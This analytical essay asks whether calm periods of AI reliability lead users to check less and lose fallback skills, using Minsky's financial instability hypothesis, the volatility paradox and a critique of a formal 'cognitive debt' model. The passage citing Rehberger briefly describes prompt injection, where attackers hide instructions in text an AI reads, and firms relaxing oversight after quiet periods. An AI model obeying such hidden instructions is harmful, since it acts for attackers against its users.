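# Does calm breed fragility in AI reliance? The objections and how to test them

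## The argument that calm breeds fragility, step by step

The American economist Hyman Minsky developed the financial instability hypothesis, a theory of why financial crises happen, in the 1970s and 1980s. Its best-known claim is that long good times lead businesses and banks into riskier kinds of debt, so calm itself leads to the next crisis. Some writers now make a similar claim about artificial intelligence. While AI systems work well, they say, people check them less and lose the ability to do without them, so a failure does more damage than it would have done earlier. The AI claim gets much of its appeal from the financial one, so it helps to know what the economists did and did not show.

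### Minsky's hypothesis

Minsky (1992) set out the theory in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*. He started from the fact that businesses borrow to buy expensive equipment and expect to repay the loans from the profits the equipment will earn. He sorted borrowers by how their income compares with what they owe. He called them "units" because households and governments borrow as well as firms.

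A hedge unit can pay all the interest and principal it owes out of its income. A speculative unit can pay the interest but not the principal when it falls due, so it has to "roll over" the debt by taking out a new loan to pay off the old one. A Ponzi unit, which need not be fraudulent, cannot cover even the interest. It has to borrow more or sell something to keep up with its payments, and as it does so its debts grow and its equity (the owners' stake) shrinks.

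A firm that owes 100,000 in principal and 50,000 in interest this year is a hedge unit if its income is 200,000, a speculative unit if its income is 80,000, and a Ponzi unit if its income is 30,000. If the interest bill rises to 90,000, the firm earning 80,000 becomes a Ponzi unit without having done anything. Minsky argued that when governments tighten money to fight inflation, speculative units turn into Ponzi units in this way, and the wealth of existing Ponzi units quickly disappears. Borrowers who are short of cash must then make forced sales (sales to meet a debt or a capital limit), which can push down prices for everyone else.

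(Minsky's examples of units that live by rolling over are governments with floating debts, corporations that issue short-term paper, and banks. In the printed text these are "typically hedge units", apparently a slip, since the sentence closes his definition of speculative finance.)

He then stated two theorems. The first is that an economy is stable under some financing arrangements and unstable under others. Where hedge finance dominates, the economy may well settle back after a disturbance; the more speculative and Ponzi finance there is, the more likely it is to amplify the disturbance. The second, more famous theorem is that over a long stretch of prosperity, the economy moves from stable arrangements to unstable ones, because the share of speculative and Ponzi units grows. No war, oil shock or bad harvest is needed to cause the instability.

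Minsky asserted this second theorem more than he derived it, though he described some of the mechanism. Bankers are "merchants of debt" who profit by inventing new ways to lend. Firms invest when they expect profits, and profits depend on how much firms invest, so optimism can sustain itself for a while. But the 1992 paper doesn't describe lenders forgetting the last crisis or misjudging the odds of the next one. The AI argument starts from that kind of misjudgement, so it needs its own evidence for it.

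Minsky also thought that historical business cycles came partly from the internal workings of capitalism and partly from the regulations and rescues that governments use to contain them. He thought that governments had made a collapse of profits like that of 1929–1933 much less likely, though possibly at the risk of more inflation. So the drift towards fragility is a tendency, and institutions affect how it ends.

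### The volatility paradox

Two decades later, Brunnermeier and Sannikov's *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (*American Economic Review*, February 2014) presented a mathematical model related to Minsky's idea. In the model, "experts" run machines and buildings more productively than "households", who have money to lend. In the basic version, experts can borrow from households but cannot sell them shares, so any loss falls first on the experts' own wealth.

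How much an expert's capital falls when their assets lose value depends on leverage, which is the value of the assets divided by the expert's own capital. An expert with 20 of their own money and 80 of borrowed money owns assets worth 100 and has a leverage of 5. If the assets lose 1% of their value, the expert loses 5% of their capital.

Brunnermeier and Sannikov separate two kinds of risk. Exogenous risk comes from outside the system, through news that capital is more or less productive than people thought, and its size is fixed in the model. Endogenous risk comes from the system itself, when experts who have lost money or fear losing it change what they hold and so move prices. After a bad shock, experts sell capital to households, who will buy it only at a lower price, and the lower price causes the experts further losses.

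A financial system can stay prone to crises, or become more so, when the outside shocks it faces are small. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this the volatility paradox. They solved the model with outside volatility set at 10% and then at ever lower values, down to 0.1%. The highest volatility that the system generated internally hardly changed, falling from 6.64% to 6.33%. With outside volatility at 0.1%, the internal peak was about 63 times as large.

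Part of the explanation is that experts choose their own leverage. When shocks are small, a thin cushion of their own wealth seems enough, so experts pay out more of their profits and the cushion shrinks along with the shocks. When outside volatility falls from 10% to 0.1%, the experts' wealth settles at about 10% of the value of all capital instead of about 47%, and their leverage in normal times rises from roughly 2 to roughly 10.

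The other part is that the assets are illiquid, meaning they lose value when they have to change hands. In the worked example, a unit of capital is worth 1.2 in an economy without financial frictions and 0.8 if households have to hold it permanently. After a shock, nobody can be sure that the experts will recover soon, so buyers have to consider that the price could fall to 0.8. That possibility alone lowers the price today. When Brunnermeier and Sannikov made households even worse at running capital, which reduced the lowest possible price, the internally generated risk rose. Outside volatility had only a weak effect on that risk.

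The result is easy to overstate. The model economy spends less time in trouble when the outside world is calm: households hold some of the capital, which is the sign of a crisis, 14.16% of the time at 10% volatility and only 3.14% of the time at 0.1%. The paradox is that this share stops falling at around 3%, when one would expect it to go to zero, and that the crisis region comes much closer to the normal state. A system in its normal state takes on average 24.2 units of model time to reach the crisis region in the rough world and 3.1 in the calmest one. (It does not shrink steadily; at 5% volatility the figure is 31.8.)

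The model also differs from Minsky's account in two ways that matter for AI. Its experts expect shocks and plan for them, so nobody is careless. And it compares economies with different fixed amounts of risk, whereas Minsky described one economy changing over a run of good years. Brunnermeier and Sannikov point out that their result fits the unusually steady years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, but their model has no mechanism by which the memory of good years wears away caution.

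### The six steps of the AI argument

The AI version replaces borrowing in Minsky's argument with reliance, which means using an AI system's output or action in place of one's own work or judgement. Reliance is often sensible. It becomes overreliance when people accept AI output that they would have done better to check, or when they would have done better to work unaided. Checking is any effort to find out whether an output is right before acting on it. The argument has six steps.

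1. A quiet period lowers perceived risk. A quiet period is a stretch of time in which users notice no serious failure, and perceived risk is the chance of failure that they believe in, which may differ from the true chance.
2. People check less and delegate more.
3. Fallback capacity shrinks. This is the share of AI-assisted work that people or substitute systems could still do if the AI were unavailable or wrong.
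4. A failure then costs more than it would have cost before the quiet period.
5. The failure hits many users at once, because they depend on the same system. Engineers call this a common-mode failure.
6. Afterwards people do not rebuild what they lost, so the next quiet period starts from a weaker position.

Hardly anyone who worries about this states all six steps. Willison (2025), a software developer, shared on his blog an essay by Johann Rehberger that covers the first two. Rehberger writes about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. He sees companies letting AI systems take consequential actions based on text they should not trust. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so the companies relax their guard or drop human oversight. He does not draw on Minsky, and takes the name for this pattern, "normalization of deviance", from Diane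 Vaughan. People have partly blamed the same habit for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay whose byline also credits three AI tools, Stein draws the same two steps from research on automation in medicine and aviation. Stein's example is a hiring manager who asks an AI system to summarise and rank hundreds of applications. The rankings look systematic, and over time the manager reads fewer applications and becomes less sure what a strong candidate looks like. If the system invents a detail or misreads an unusual career, the manager may never find out. Stein gives no measurements for this illustration, but it shows why the word "notice" belongs in step 1. A period can be quiet even when the system makes errors, as long as the user sees no trace of them.

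Checking less can be reasonable. Someone who reads every AI-drafted letter while one in ten is wrong, and every twentieth letter once the error rate has dropped to one in a thousand, may be using their time well. Checking less is complacent only if it falls further than the system's record justifies. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety improvement has made an activity safer, which cancels part or all of the improvement. The experts in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model behave much like this when they let their cushions shrink. So steps 1 and 2 have two versions. In the first, people misjudge the risk, and in the second, they judge it correctly and still end up with less protection. The remedies would differ, since better information about error rates helps only in the first version.

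Most warnings about AI and skills concern step 3. Eric So, in a talk reported by MIT Sloan, urged people to preserve their ability to recognise when AI tools are wrong and to act when they fail. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this worry with two equations, in which better AI leads people to delegate more, and people who delegate more get less practice and forget. But fallback capacity includes more than personal skill. Stein's manager might have a colleague who still reads applications, or a second ranking system from another supplier. An office can therefore lose much of its skill and keep most of its fallback capacity. It can also keep its skilled people and still be unable to cope because there are now too few of them for the volume of work.

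Step 4 compares a failure after the quiet period with the same failure before it, rather than life with AI and life without it. Suppose an AI tool fails on one day in 100 and each failure costs a firm 10,000, an average of 100 a day. The tool improves until it fails on one day in 1,000. By then the staff have lost so much practice that each failure costs 50,000, an average of 50 a day. The firm is better off on average but much worse off on the day of a failure. A person can accept the argument up to this point and still think the firm was right to adopt the tool, provided it can survive a failure.

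Whether a firm can survive an AI failure depends partly on whether other firms' AI fails at the same time, which is why step 5 is so important to the argument. A firm whose AI fails alone can hire help or send its customers elsewhere for a week. If the same model ranks applicants for thousands of employers and goes wrong for all of them, there is little help to hire. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, study the financial version, in which investors who use similar AI systems receive partly the same mistaken signal and so err together. Without step 5, the argument describes many separate accidents, which may be costly but do not add up to a crisis in Minsky's sense.

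Step 6 turns the process into a cycle. If people respond to each failure by practising again, hiring staff or adding a second system, fragility cannot build up for long. Meng and Chen, like Park and colleagues, give a reason to doubt that people will recover so easily. Skills decline while AI does the work, so people have less to build on by the time they want those skills back. The model of Park and colleagues assumes that learning requires some existing capability, so people who have lost nearly all of it relearn extremely slowly. Others have assumed otherwise, and much of step 6 depends on this assumption.

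Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, puts all six steps into one formal model and keeps Minsky's vocabulary, down to hedge, speculative and Ponzi "cognition".

### A different claim about AI and debt

People also invoke Minsky for a different worry, that companies are borrowing too much to build AI and that the investment is a bubble. His categories apply directly to this worry because it is about finance. One would ask whether the income of the firms that build data centres covers both interest and principal, only interest, or neither, and whether lenders will keep refinancing them.

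The argument about reliance is about AI's users. Its six steps would apply to a hospital or law firm that depended heavily on AI even if it had borrowed nothing to use it. Either claim can be true while the other is false. AI companies could go bankrupt in large numbers while their customers kept all their skills, and an industry that paid for all its data centres out of past profits could still leave its customers helpless in an outage. The claims are connected at step 5, because the bankruptcy of a widely used supplier is one way a failure could reach all its users at once. Debt is therefore a possible trigger, but users' dependence is not itself a kind of debt, and heavy borrowing by AI companies is not evidence that their customers have stopped checking AI output.

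### Three objections

Critics of the AI argument can say that AI systems fail too often and too visibly for perceived risk to fall, so people keep checking (steps 1 and 2). They can say that dependence on AI differs from leverage because no debt falls due and no lender can force a sale, so shrinking fallback capacity need not produce larger losses that strike everyone together (steps 3 to 5). They can also point out that societies came to depend on electricity and computing without collapsing, which suggests that people adapt after failures and build the protection they need (step 6).

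The objection about visible failures and the one about electricity are in tension. The first assumes AI fails often enough to keep people on guard, while the second assumes AI will become dependable, or that people will learn to live with its failures as they did with power cuts. Both could still be right about different uses, or about the same use at different times. If so, the period to worry about is between the two, when a system is good enough that people have stopped watching it but nobody has yet built a backup for when it fails.

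## A formal model of the argument and the assumptions it needs

Meng's model, in a preliminary paper of June 2026, shows that a quiet period can lead people into a fragile position, but only if several other assumptions hold. The three objections are to different assumptions.

### Ability, debt and the choice to use AI

Meng gives each person two stocks. Unaided ability, k, is how well the person can reason, check and transfer knowledge without AI. Debt, b, is the pile of work that the person produced with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct alone. In every period the person chooses a, the share of the mentally demanding steps to hand to AI (from 0 to 1), and x, the amount of deliberate practice, such as working a problem by hand. The stocks then change as follows:

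next k = (1 − δ)k + ℓ(1 − a) + νx

next b = (1 + r)b + d(a) − ρx

Ability decays at the rate δ. People regain some of it by doing part of the work themselves, ℓ(1 − a), and some by practising, νx. Debt grows at an interest rate r, which reflects Meng's view that gaps in basic knowledge make it harder to learn more and to spot errors. Handing work to AI adds debt, d(a), and each further step handed over adds more than the one before. Practice reduces debt by ρx, but debt cannot fall below zero.

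In an ordinary period, output is ability k times a factor that equals 1 without AI and rises with a, so people with more ability gain more from AI. In a "stress" period (an outage, an invented fact in a critical task, or a problem beyond the AI's range), the AI helps less and the person also loses an amount proportional to the debt b, which has no effect on output in ordinary periods.

People choose how much work to hand to AI, a, by weighing the extra output now against the learning they give up and the debt they take on. Under Meng's Proposition 1, the best choice involves some AI use and some new debt. People hand over more when AI is better, when they are more able, and when they think stress is unlikely, and less when they care more about the future.

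*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the use of "debt" in software to Cunningham, who used it in 1992 for shipping immature code quickly at the risk of serious quality problems later. Kosmyna and colleagues have since used "cognitive debt" for a person's declining mental engagement, and Storey for a team's loss of shared understanding of the system it maintains. Meng mixes two meanings, describing b both as a pile of unchecked work and as the gap between what a task demands and what the person can do. The equation for b has no upper limit, so it suits a pile, which can keep growing, better than a gap, which can't be bigger than the task. It therefore describes a translator who has become rusty less well than a company whose software nobody understands.

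### The cognitive Minsky moment

People in the model cannot see how indebted everyone is. They judge the risk of a crisis only from how often crises have happened:

next belief = (1 − λ) × old belief, plus λ if a crisis occurred

The learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest period counts. If λ is 0.05, someone who first estimates the risk at 30% per period lowers that estimate to 5% after 35 quiet periods. A crisis then raises the estimate to just under 10%, and about 13 more quiet periods bring it back to 5%.

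The true probability of a crisis depends on what Meng calls cognitive leverage, B/K, which is average debt divided by average ability. The probability is zero when nobody has debt and approaches 1 as B/K grows without limit. The probability is also higher when a few AI suppliers dominate the market. In the model, a crisis hits everyone in the same period, so Meng assumes the common-mode failure of step 5 rather than deriving it.

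In Proposition 2, the "cognitive Minsky moment", perceived risk falls with each period that passes without a crisis. People respond by handing more work to AI, so they learn less and take on more debt. This raises B/K and the true probability of a crisis. If the run lasts long enough, perceived risk drops below true risk. Proposition 3 adds that expected losses then grow faster than leverage, at least near the point where losses begin, because a higher B/K makes a crisis both more likely and more severe.

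### The practice terms missing from the proof

The proof that B/K rises is in Appendix C of the paper, where Meng uses these equations for the averages:

next B = (1 + r)B + d(a)

next K = (1 − δ)K + ℓ(1 − a)

Both practice terms are missing, −ρx from the first line and νx from the second, but they should not be zero. By Meng's own equation 15, people practise until the marginal cost of practice equals its discounted return, which is positive because practice builds ability and clears debt. They would skip practice altogether only if its marginal cost exceeded that return even at zero practice, and the proof does not assume this.

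With the terms put back, B/K rises only if

r + δ + (d(a) − ρx)/B > (ℓ(1 − a) + νx)/K

and this can fail. The simplest case is a person who starts without debt. For that person, next b equals d(a) − ρx, or zero if practice would clear more than the new debt. So as long as ρx is at least d(a), the person ends the period with no debt, starts the next one in the same position, and stays out of debt for good. If everyone does this, B/K remains at zero, and so does the true probability of a crisis. Perceived risk falls throughout the quiet period, and people are right to let it fall.

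Calm still works against them, though. As perceived risk falls, they hand over more work, so d(a) rises. They also have less reason to practise, since in Meng's Appendix I the future cost of debt is proportional to perceived risk. Some reason remains, because ability raises output in ordinary periods too. So, other things equal, calm puts someone in debt only if they would practise too little to cover the new debt once they had come to think a crisis impossible. In that case, debt begins at some point during the calm and the mechanism works as Meng describes.

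Meng partly concedes the point in the main text, remarking that leverage drifts upward unless people reduce it through practice. The paper's policy advice also relies on the missing terms. Meng argues that people use more AI than would be best for everyone (Proposition 5) because nobody pays for the risk they add to the whole system, and recommends a tax on AI use and compulsory exams taken without AI. The exams are a way to raise x.

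The argument also depends heavily on the interest rate r. Suppose each period adds 0.05 of new debt and practice clears 0.03, leaving 0.02. The table shows the resulting debt at the 10% interest rate that Meng uses in the simulations, with no interest, and with old gaps fading by 10% a period because the work they relate to stops mattering.

| Growth of existing debt per period | Debt after 20 periods | After 40 | After 80 |
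|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | 1.15 | 8.85 | 409 |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| −10% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the simulations, the worst zone, called the Ponzi zone, begins when the ratio of debt to ability (B/K) reaches 1.2. If ability stays at 1, debt reaches that level in the 21st period with 10% interest and in the 60th with no interest. If old gaps fade, debt never reaches it. Meng assumes that debt compounds faster than ability decays, because otherwise leverage could correct itself through decay. That seems backwards, since decay shrinks K and raises B/K. The assumption that debt compounds at all matters more.

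*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a model of how firms manage workers' skills as AI improves, contains a similar threshold. Workers less skilled than the AI lose skill if their engagement with the task is below a critical level and gain skill if it is above. Those at least as skilled as the AI keep the skill they have.

Meng's Proposition 6 gives nearly the opposite result for the most skilled. The more able person gets more out of AI, uses more of it, learns less, and eventually falls below the person who started weaker. Meng accepts that this reversal disappears if AI helps weaker workers more at the margin. Even under the paper's own assumptions, the reversal could not last, because the person who has fallen behind now uses less AI and learns more, which closes the gap.

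### What a quiet run does to beliefs

The belief rule leads people to misjudge risk as reliance grows because it ignores that the risk of a crisis depends on how much they rely on AI. If that risk were constant, the rule would be reasonable, since beliefs would fluctuate around the right value.

In the introduction, Meng calls the gap between perceived and true risk "a necessary consequence of rational Bayesian updating". A Bayesian revises probabilities correctly in the light of evidence. Meng later takes this back, saying that a Bayesian who knew how crises arise could work out that leverage was building up and would not necessarily relax, so the gap comes from people's mistaken picture of the risk.

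Guzman and Howitt (2015) ran into the same issue when they modelled Minsky's own hypothesis in *Learning, Expectations, and the Financial Instability Hypothesis*, which compares different ways of forming expectations. If people already know the true odds, they learn nothing from a run of good years and their view of the risk doesn't change, which contradicts Minsky. If they have to learn the odds from experience, their expectations become steadier during the good years, whether they learn by Bayes' rule or by a simpler one. Guzman and Howitt then argue, without modelling it, that such people would save less and borrow more.

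People can relax during a calm period without making a mistake. Suppose a new AI tool fails in either 10% or 1% of periods, and a user thinks the two rates equally likely. The user's estimate of the risk is 5.5%. After 20 periods without a failure, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the tool is the reliable kind at 87%, and the estimated risk falls to about 2.2%. *A reconsideration of Minsky's financial instability hypothesis* (Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues, 2015) models a financial crisis using this kind of updating. Investors in the model rationally become more optimistic in good times, borrow more and move into riskier projects, so defaults are worse when the downturn comes. Applied to AI, this would produce greater reliance and a more damaging failure, which covers much of the six-step argument, but not the systematic underestimate of risk in Proposition 2.

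Williams (2015), in *Financial Instability via Adaptive Learning*, uses a model closer to Meng's. His investors believe that share returns come from a fixed distribution and estimate its average and spread from past returns. A few good dividends make shares look better and safer, so investors buy more, which raises prices and seems to confirm the estimate. They overlook their own effect on prices, much as Meng's users overlook their own effect on the risk. But a boom in Williams's model can end when prices climb so fast that investors start to see shares as more volatile. Meng's users get no such warning because they learn only from crises.

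*Technology Shocks and Predictable Minsky Cycles* produces Minsky's pattern without any misjudgement. The people in its model foresee the future perfectly, but the model adds advance news of a technology shock and an innovative sector that starts with no debt. Because borrowing rather than misjudgement has to generate the pattern, the model is less helpful to the AI argument, which must first show that reliance behaves like borrowing.

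### How long calm can last

Meng's simulation shows 80 periods without a crisis. Even if the risk stayed at 5% per period, the chance of 80 quiet periods would be 0.95 to the power of 80, or about 1.7% (one run in sixty). Under Proposition 2, however, the risk does not stay constant. If it climbed steadily from zero to 20% over the 80 periods, the chance would be roughly one in five thousand.

A mechanism that makes crises more likely as calm goes on should therefore end most quiet periods early, before leverage becomes extreme. This doesn't refute the model, because leverage can do damage well before the 80th period, and if many professions or countries went through the process separately, a few would avoid a crisis for a long time by chance and end up badly exposed. But Meng's proof that perceived risk eventually falls below true risk lets the quiet period continue forever, and Meng gives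 no reason to expect perceived risk to fall that far within a quiet period of likely length.

The effect of calm on beliefs also shrinks over time. With λ at 0.05 and a starting belief of 30%, perceived risk drops by 1.5 percentage points in the first quiet period and by less than 0.03 points in the 80th, because little perceived risk remains. Meng also assumes that AI gets worse as people rely on it, since developers train new models on AI-written material and fewer people can catch the errors. Worse AI leads people to hand over less. Proposition 2 requires the effect of beliefs to outweigh that of falling quality in every period, and Meng notes that this is more plausible when the quiet period is short.

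Appendix C leaves out another effect that holds reliance back. In the model, people with less ability gain less from AI and so use it less. If ability falls during the quiet period, this also limits reliance, and the effect of beliefs has to outweigh both.

### The false-correction loop

Proposition 4 gives conditions under which people rely on AI more after it has failed them, a pattern Meng calls the false-correction loop. Suppose people must reach some minimum output to keep their jobs or customers, and their ability has declined. Someone with an ability of 1 whose AI multiplies it by 1.5 produces 1.5. If ability drops to 0.9 and the target is still 1.5, the multiplier has to rise to about 1.67. Practice raises ability only later, so the person has to use more AI now.

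Under Meng's condition, people who have lost ability turn to AI even more if output today is worth more than recovering that ability. Combined with the rule by which people chose their level of AI use before the crisis, this means the pressure to produce must have risen by roughly as much as ability has fallen, if nothing else has changed. After losing a fifth of their ability, for example, people turn to AI even more if a unit of output is now worth about 1.25 times what it was before, or slightly less if they had already allowed for some risk. That could easily happen in a law firm with a filing deadline, but is less likely in a public office where work can wait.

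For debt to grow as well, new debt must exceed what practice clears. Meng states that condition here, which makes its absence from Proposition 2 more puzzling. For leverage to keep rising until the next crisis, the output target must bind and practice must fall short in every period until then.

The condition leaves out beliefs. Under the belief rule, only a crisis raises perceived risk, and higher perceived risk should make people use less AI and practise more, which would make the loop less likely. On the other hand, practice in the model takes effort but no time away from output. In most jobs, practice takes working hours that people under pressure do not have, so the loop may be more likely than the equations suggest.

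### Which objection denies which assumption

| What the result needs | Objection that denies it |
|---|---|
| Many periods pass without a crisis | AI fails too often and too visibly |
| People learn about risk only from crises | AI fails too often and too visibly: small errors teach them too |
| Calm raises AI use by more than worsening AI lowers it | AI fails too often and too visibly: users would notice the decline |
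| Unmet debt compounds and adds to losses in a crisis | Dependence is not leverage |
| The risk of a crisis that hits everyone rises with B/K | Dependence is not leverage |
| New debt exceeds what practice clears | Societies absorbed electricity and computing |
| People respond to failure with more AI | Societies absorbed electricity and computing |

The model can barely represent the objection about frequent failure. The probability of a stress period depends only on users' leverage and market concentration, not on how good the AI is. If nobody has any debt, stress periods never happen, even though Meng counts simple outages among them. The equations cannot represent a user who sees the AI make mistakes every day for technical reasons. They also cannot represent progress, since AI quality can fall below its starting level but never rise above it. Better AI would lead people to hand over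 more work, which fits the argument, but it should also fail less often.

Two months earlier, Meng and Chen had themselves described the risk from lost skill in financial markets as formally distinct from the risk from borrowing, because lost skill depletes people's judgement, whereas a debt crisis depletes financial capital. They concluded that the remedy is to preserve skill, whereas banks need capital requirements. *Cognitive Debt* nonetheless uses interest, Ponzi positions and a proposed "cognitive reserve" modelled on bank capital rules.

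Growing reliance that proves hard to reverse would not by itself confirm Meng's account, because other models produce it with no change in perceived risk. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) presents a model in which people copy colleagues who do better. Their skill drifts towards 1 while they work unaided and towards 0 while they use AI. Experts, whose unaided work is worth 1, take up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than that. Once everyone has lost their skill, they go back to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work drops below 0.32 at one speed of relearning, or 0.49 at twice that speed. This threshold depends on how quickly people relearn, not on how quickly they lost the skill, because anyone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and needs time to become worth copying. Temporarily low prices can therefore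 leave people reliant on AI after prices have gone back up.

If Lambiotte has the mechanism right, making skills easier to relearn would bring people back from high AI use, but reminding them of the risk would not. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) also finds that skill loss can hold a population in either a low-use or a high-use state. It adds that high use is harder to reverse when AI outputs are more varied, because AI-assisted work loses value when outputs are alike. This complicates Meng's advice to limit the concentration of the AI market. If more suppliers meant more varied outputs, breaking up a dominant supplier could make a common-mode failure less likely but dependence harder to undo.

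Meng has not fitted the model to data, so it shows that calm could breed fragility but not whether it does. The motivating evidence includes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants who relied heavily on AI did worse than a control group on problems beyond the AI's range. Meng calls this a short-run analogue of the mechanism, and the experiment didn't follow anyone through a quiet period.

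Meng chose the values used in the simulations, and some of them conflict with the theory. Appendix I requires the discount factor times (1 + r) to be below 1, but the listed values, 0.95 for the discount factor and 10% for r, give 1.045. Meng does not list a value for the learning rate λ, which sets how fast calm lowers perceived risk.

The finance papers go further by fitting parts of their models to data. Meng and Chen estimated some of their quantities from the US share holdings that 10,957 institutional managers reported between 2013 and 2024, although they inferred AI use from how alike the portfolios had become. *Real Credit Cycles* (2026) tests a Minsky-style account in which firms overreact to news, and sets the size of the overreaction from the forecast errors of managers at listed American companies. In the model, defaults and the extra interest that risky borrowers pay rise in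 bad times when firms overreact, and the pattern reverses when firms have rational expectations. Fitting Meng's belief rule to data in the same way would require period-by-period records of how likely users thought an AI failure was and how often the AI actually failed.

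## Whether AI fails often and visibly enough to keep users alert

A critic can object to step 1 of the AI argument. People relax only after a quiet period, the critic says, and AI users don't get one. AI constantly makes mistakes, everybody knows it does, and even its developers tell users to verify its output. A lender in a long boom may see hardly any defaults for years, whereas someone who works with a chatbot all day may find an error within hours. So perceived risk should stay high and people should keep checking.

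AI failures can keep users alert only if they happen often and users notice them. There is good evidence that they happen often. The evidence that users notice them is weaker, and for some kinds of error it suggests that users don't.

### How often AI gets things wrong in everyday use

The European Broadcasting Union (2025), an association of public broadcasters, tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. It found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Google's Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers.

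The BBC had run an earlier version of the study, and the EBU found that the share of answers with a significant issue in the BBC's results fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The two studies were published about eight months apart. At that pace, the share would halve roughly every 17 months and still be around 18% in early 2027, but two readings are weak evidence of a trend. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU is looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

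The share of news answers in which chatbots repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025, then fell to about 29% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. These figures are second-hand, from a marketing site called Elite Content Marketer that collects AI statistics, but they are a reason not to assume that every error rate falls as models improve.

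Progress has been much faster on invented references, which became the best-known kind of "hallucination" (text that an AI system makes up and presents as fact). Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave recent models the prompts from a 2023 experiment in which 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited did not exist. The recent models rarely made up a reference, though some still did. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models, found that improvement depended on the provider. Two people who use AI may therefore see it fail at quite different rates.

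### What frequent failure does to perceived risk

Users in Meng's model learn about risk only from crises, but in the critic's version they learn from every failure they notice, including small ones. Suppose the critic's users follow the same belief rule with a learning rate λ of 0.1, so that each period's belief is 0.9 times the previous one, plus 0.1 if they noticed a failure.

Someone who starts with a perceived risk of 0.30 and notices no failures for ten periods ends up at 0.30 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.10. Further quiet periods would take it close to zero. If this person instead notices one failure in every ten periods, perceived risk settles into a cycle, falling from about 0.15 just after a failure to about 0.06 nine periods later. The average is 0.10, which is the true rate. So the critic is right that regular failures keep perceived risk from falling toward zero, provided that users see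 them.

If users notice only a fraction v of failures and the true failure rate is p, then a belief b stops changing, on average, when its decline during quiet periods, λb, equals its increase from noticed failures, λvp. Belief therefore settles around vp. The learning rate λ cancels out, so it affects how fast people adjust and how much their belief fluctuates, but not the level it settles around. If a tool fails in one period in five and its user notices a quarter of the failures, perceived risk settles around 5%, the same as for a tool that fails in one period in twenty and whose failures are all noticed.

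Falling error rates alone therefore don't make people complacent. If a tool's failure rate drops from 20% to 10% and users still notice 80% of failures, perceived risk drops from 16% to 8%. Users still slightly underestimate the risk, but their perception has fallen in proportion to the real improvement. If the share of failures they notice also drops, from 80% to 20%, perceived risk falls from 16% to 2%. Users then believe the tool has become eight times as safe, when it has become only twice as safe.

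Publicity can still alert users to failures they didn't notice themselves. If each of ten users has an independent 2% chance of noticing a failure in a given period, and they tell one another about every failure they notice, the chance that the group hears of at least one is about 18%. The critic might reasonably say that newspapers and office gossip spread word of AI failures in this way on a large scale.

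### Failures that users see and failures that they miss

Users notice outages, and code that won't run stops the programmer at once. For failures like these, v is close to 1 and the critic's case is strong. But a false quotation, a misreading of a report or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist looks much like a correct one, and a user who doesn't check it won't learn that the AI failed.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that organisations rarely adopt a system on a large scale if it looks obviously broken, so the systems in wide use are mostly those whose failures are harder to see. They also argue that severe failures may be too rare to correct people's reliance. The belief rule gives the same result, because a noticed failure adds at most 0.1 to the belief, and almost 90% of that increase is gone after 20 quiet periods. Their article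 is a perspective paper with schematic diagrams, so it explains how the problem could arise but does not measure it.

AI errors can be measured in scientific references, because a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large archives. Some references were untraceable even before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors and gaps in the databases, so they treated only the increase since then as invented. They estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. Invented references were a small share of the total, between about 0.2% and 1.9% in August 2025, depending on the archive.

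Zhao and colleagues also tracked the invented references that authors had missed. On arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, 78.8% got past the moderators. Moderators do not audit reference lists and may have rejected the other papers for different reasons, so the share they noticed could be well below the remaining 21.2%. The researchers then followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals. After editors and reviewers had handled the papers, 85.3% of the invented references were still there, so v for these readers was about 15% at most. Science should be one of the easier places to catch such errors, since anyone can search for a title.

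Authors may catch more invented references than this suggests. In experiments, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that models produced were invented, far more than the share in finished papers. Authors find many of their references without AI, but some must also be finding and deleting fakes. No archive records these deletions, so it is unknown how often authors notice fakes, which is what the critic most needs to know.

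The errors that get through have become more common. *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports an audit that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They checked 21.6 million references with digital identifiers in 500,000 papers. They found suspect references in 6.3 papers per 10,000 in 2023, 15.4 in 2025, and 23 in the first quarter of 2026. Two experts checked a sample of 400 suspect references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. The audit can't show that AI produced all of them, and just 27 papers accounted for more than a third of the suspect references.

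Plausible errors also create a feedback loop that the simple formula leaves out. People find these errors mainly by checking, so less checking lowers v, which lowers perceived risk and reduces checking further. Suppose a tool fails in 5% of tasks, and its user checks every output when perceived risk is at least 10%. Below that, the share checked falls in proportion to perceived risk, to half at 5% and a tenth at 1%. Some failures are impossible to miss, but the user finds the others only by checking the outputs that contain them.

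| Share of failures that are impossible to miss | Perceived risk settles near | Share of outputs checked |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.4% | 44% |
| 20% | 1.7% | 17% |
| None | 0% | None |

The true risk is 5% in every row. The 10% threshold is invented and the calculation ignores chance, so the exact figures don't matter much. The last row matters because it shows that when every failure looks plausible, a user who checks in this way ends up checking nothing, even though the tool still fails in 5% of tasks.

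### Users who became harder to please

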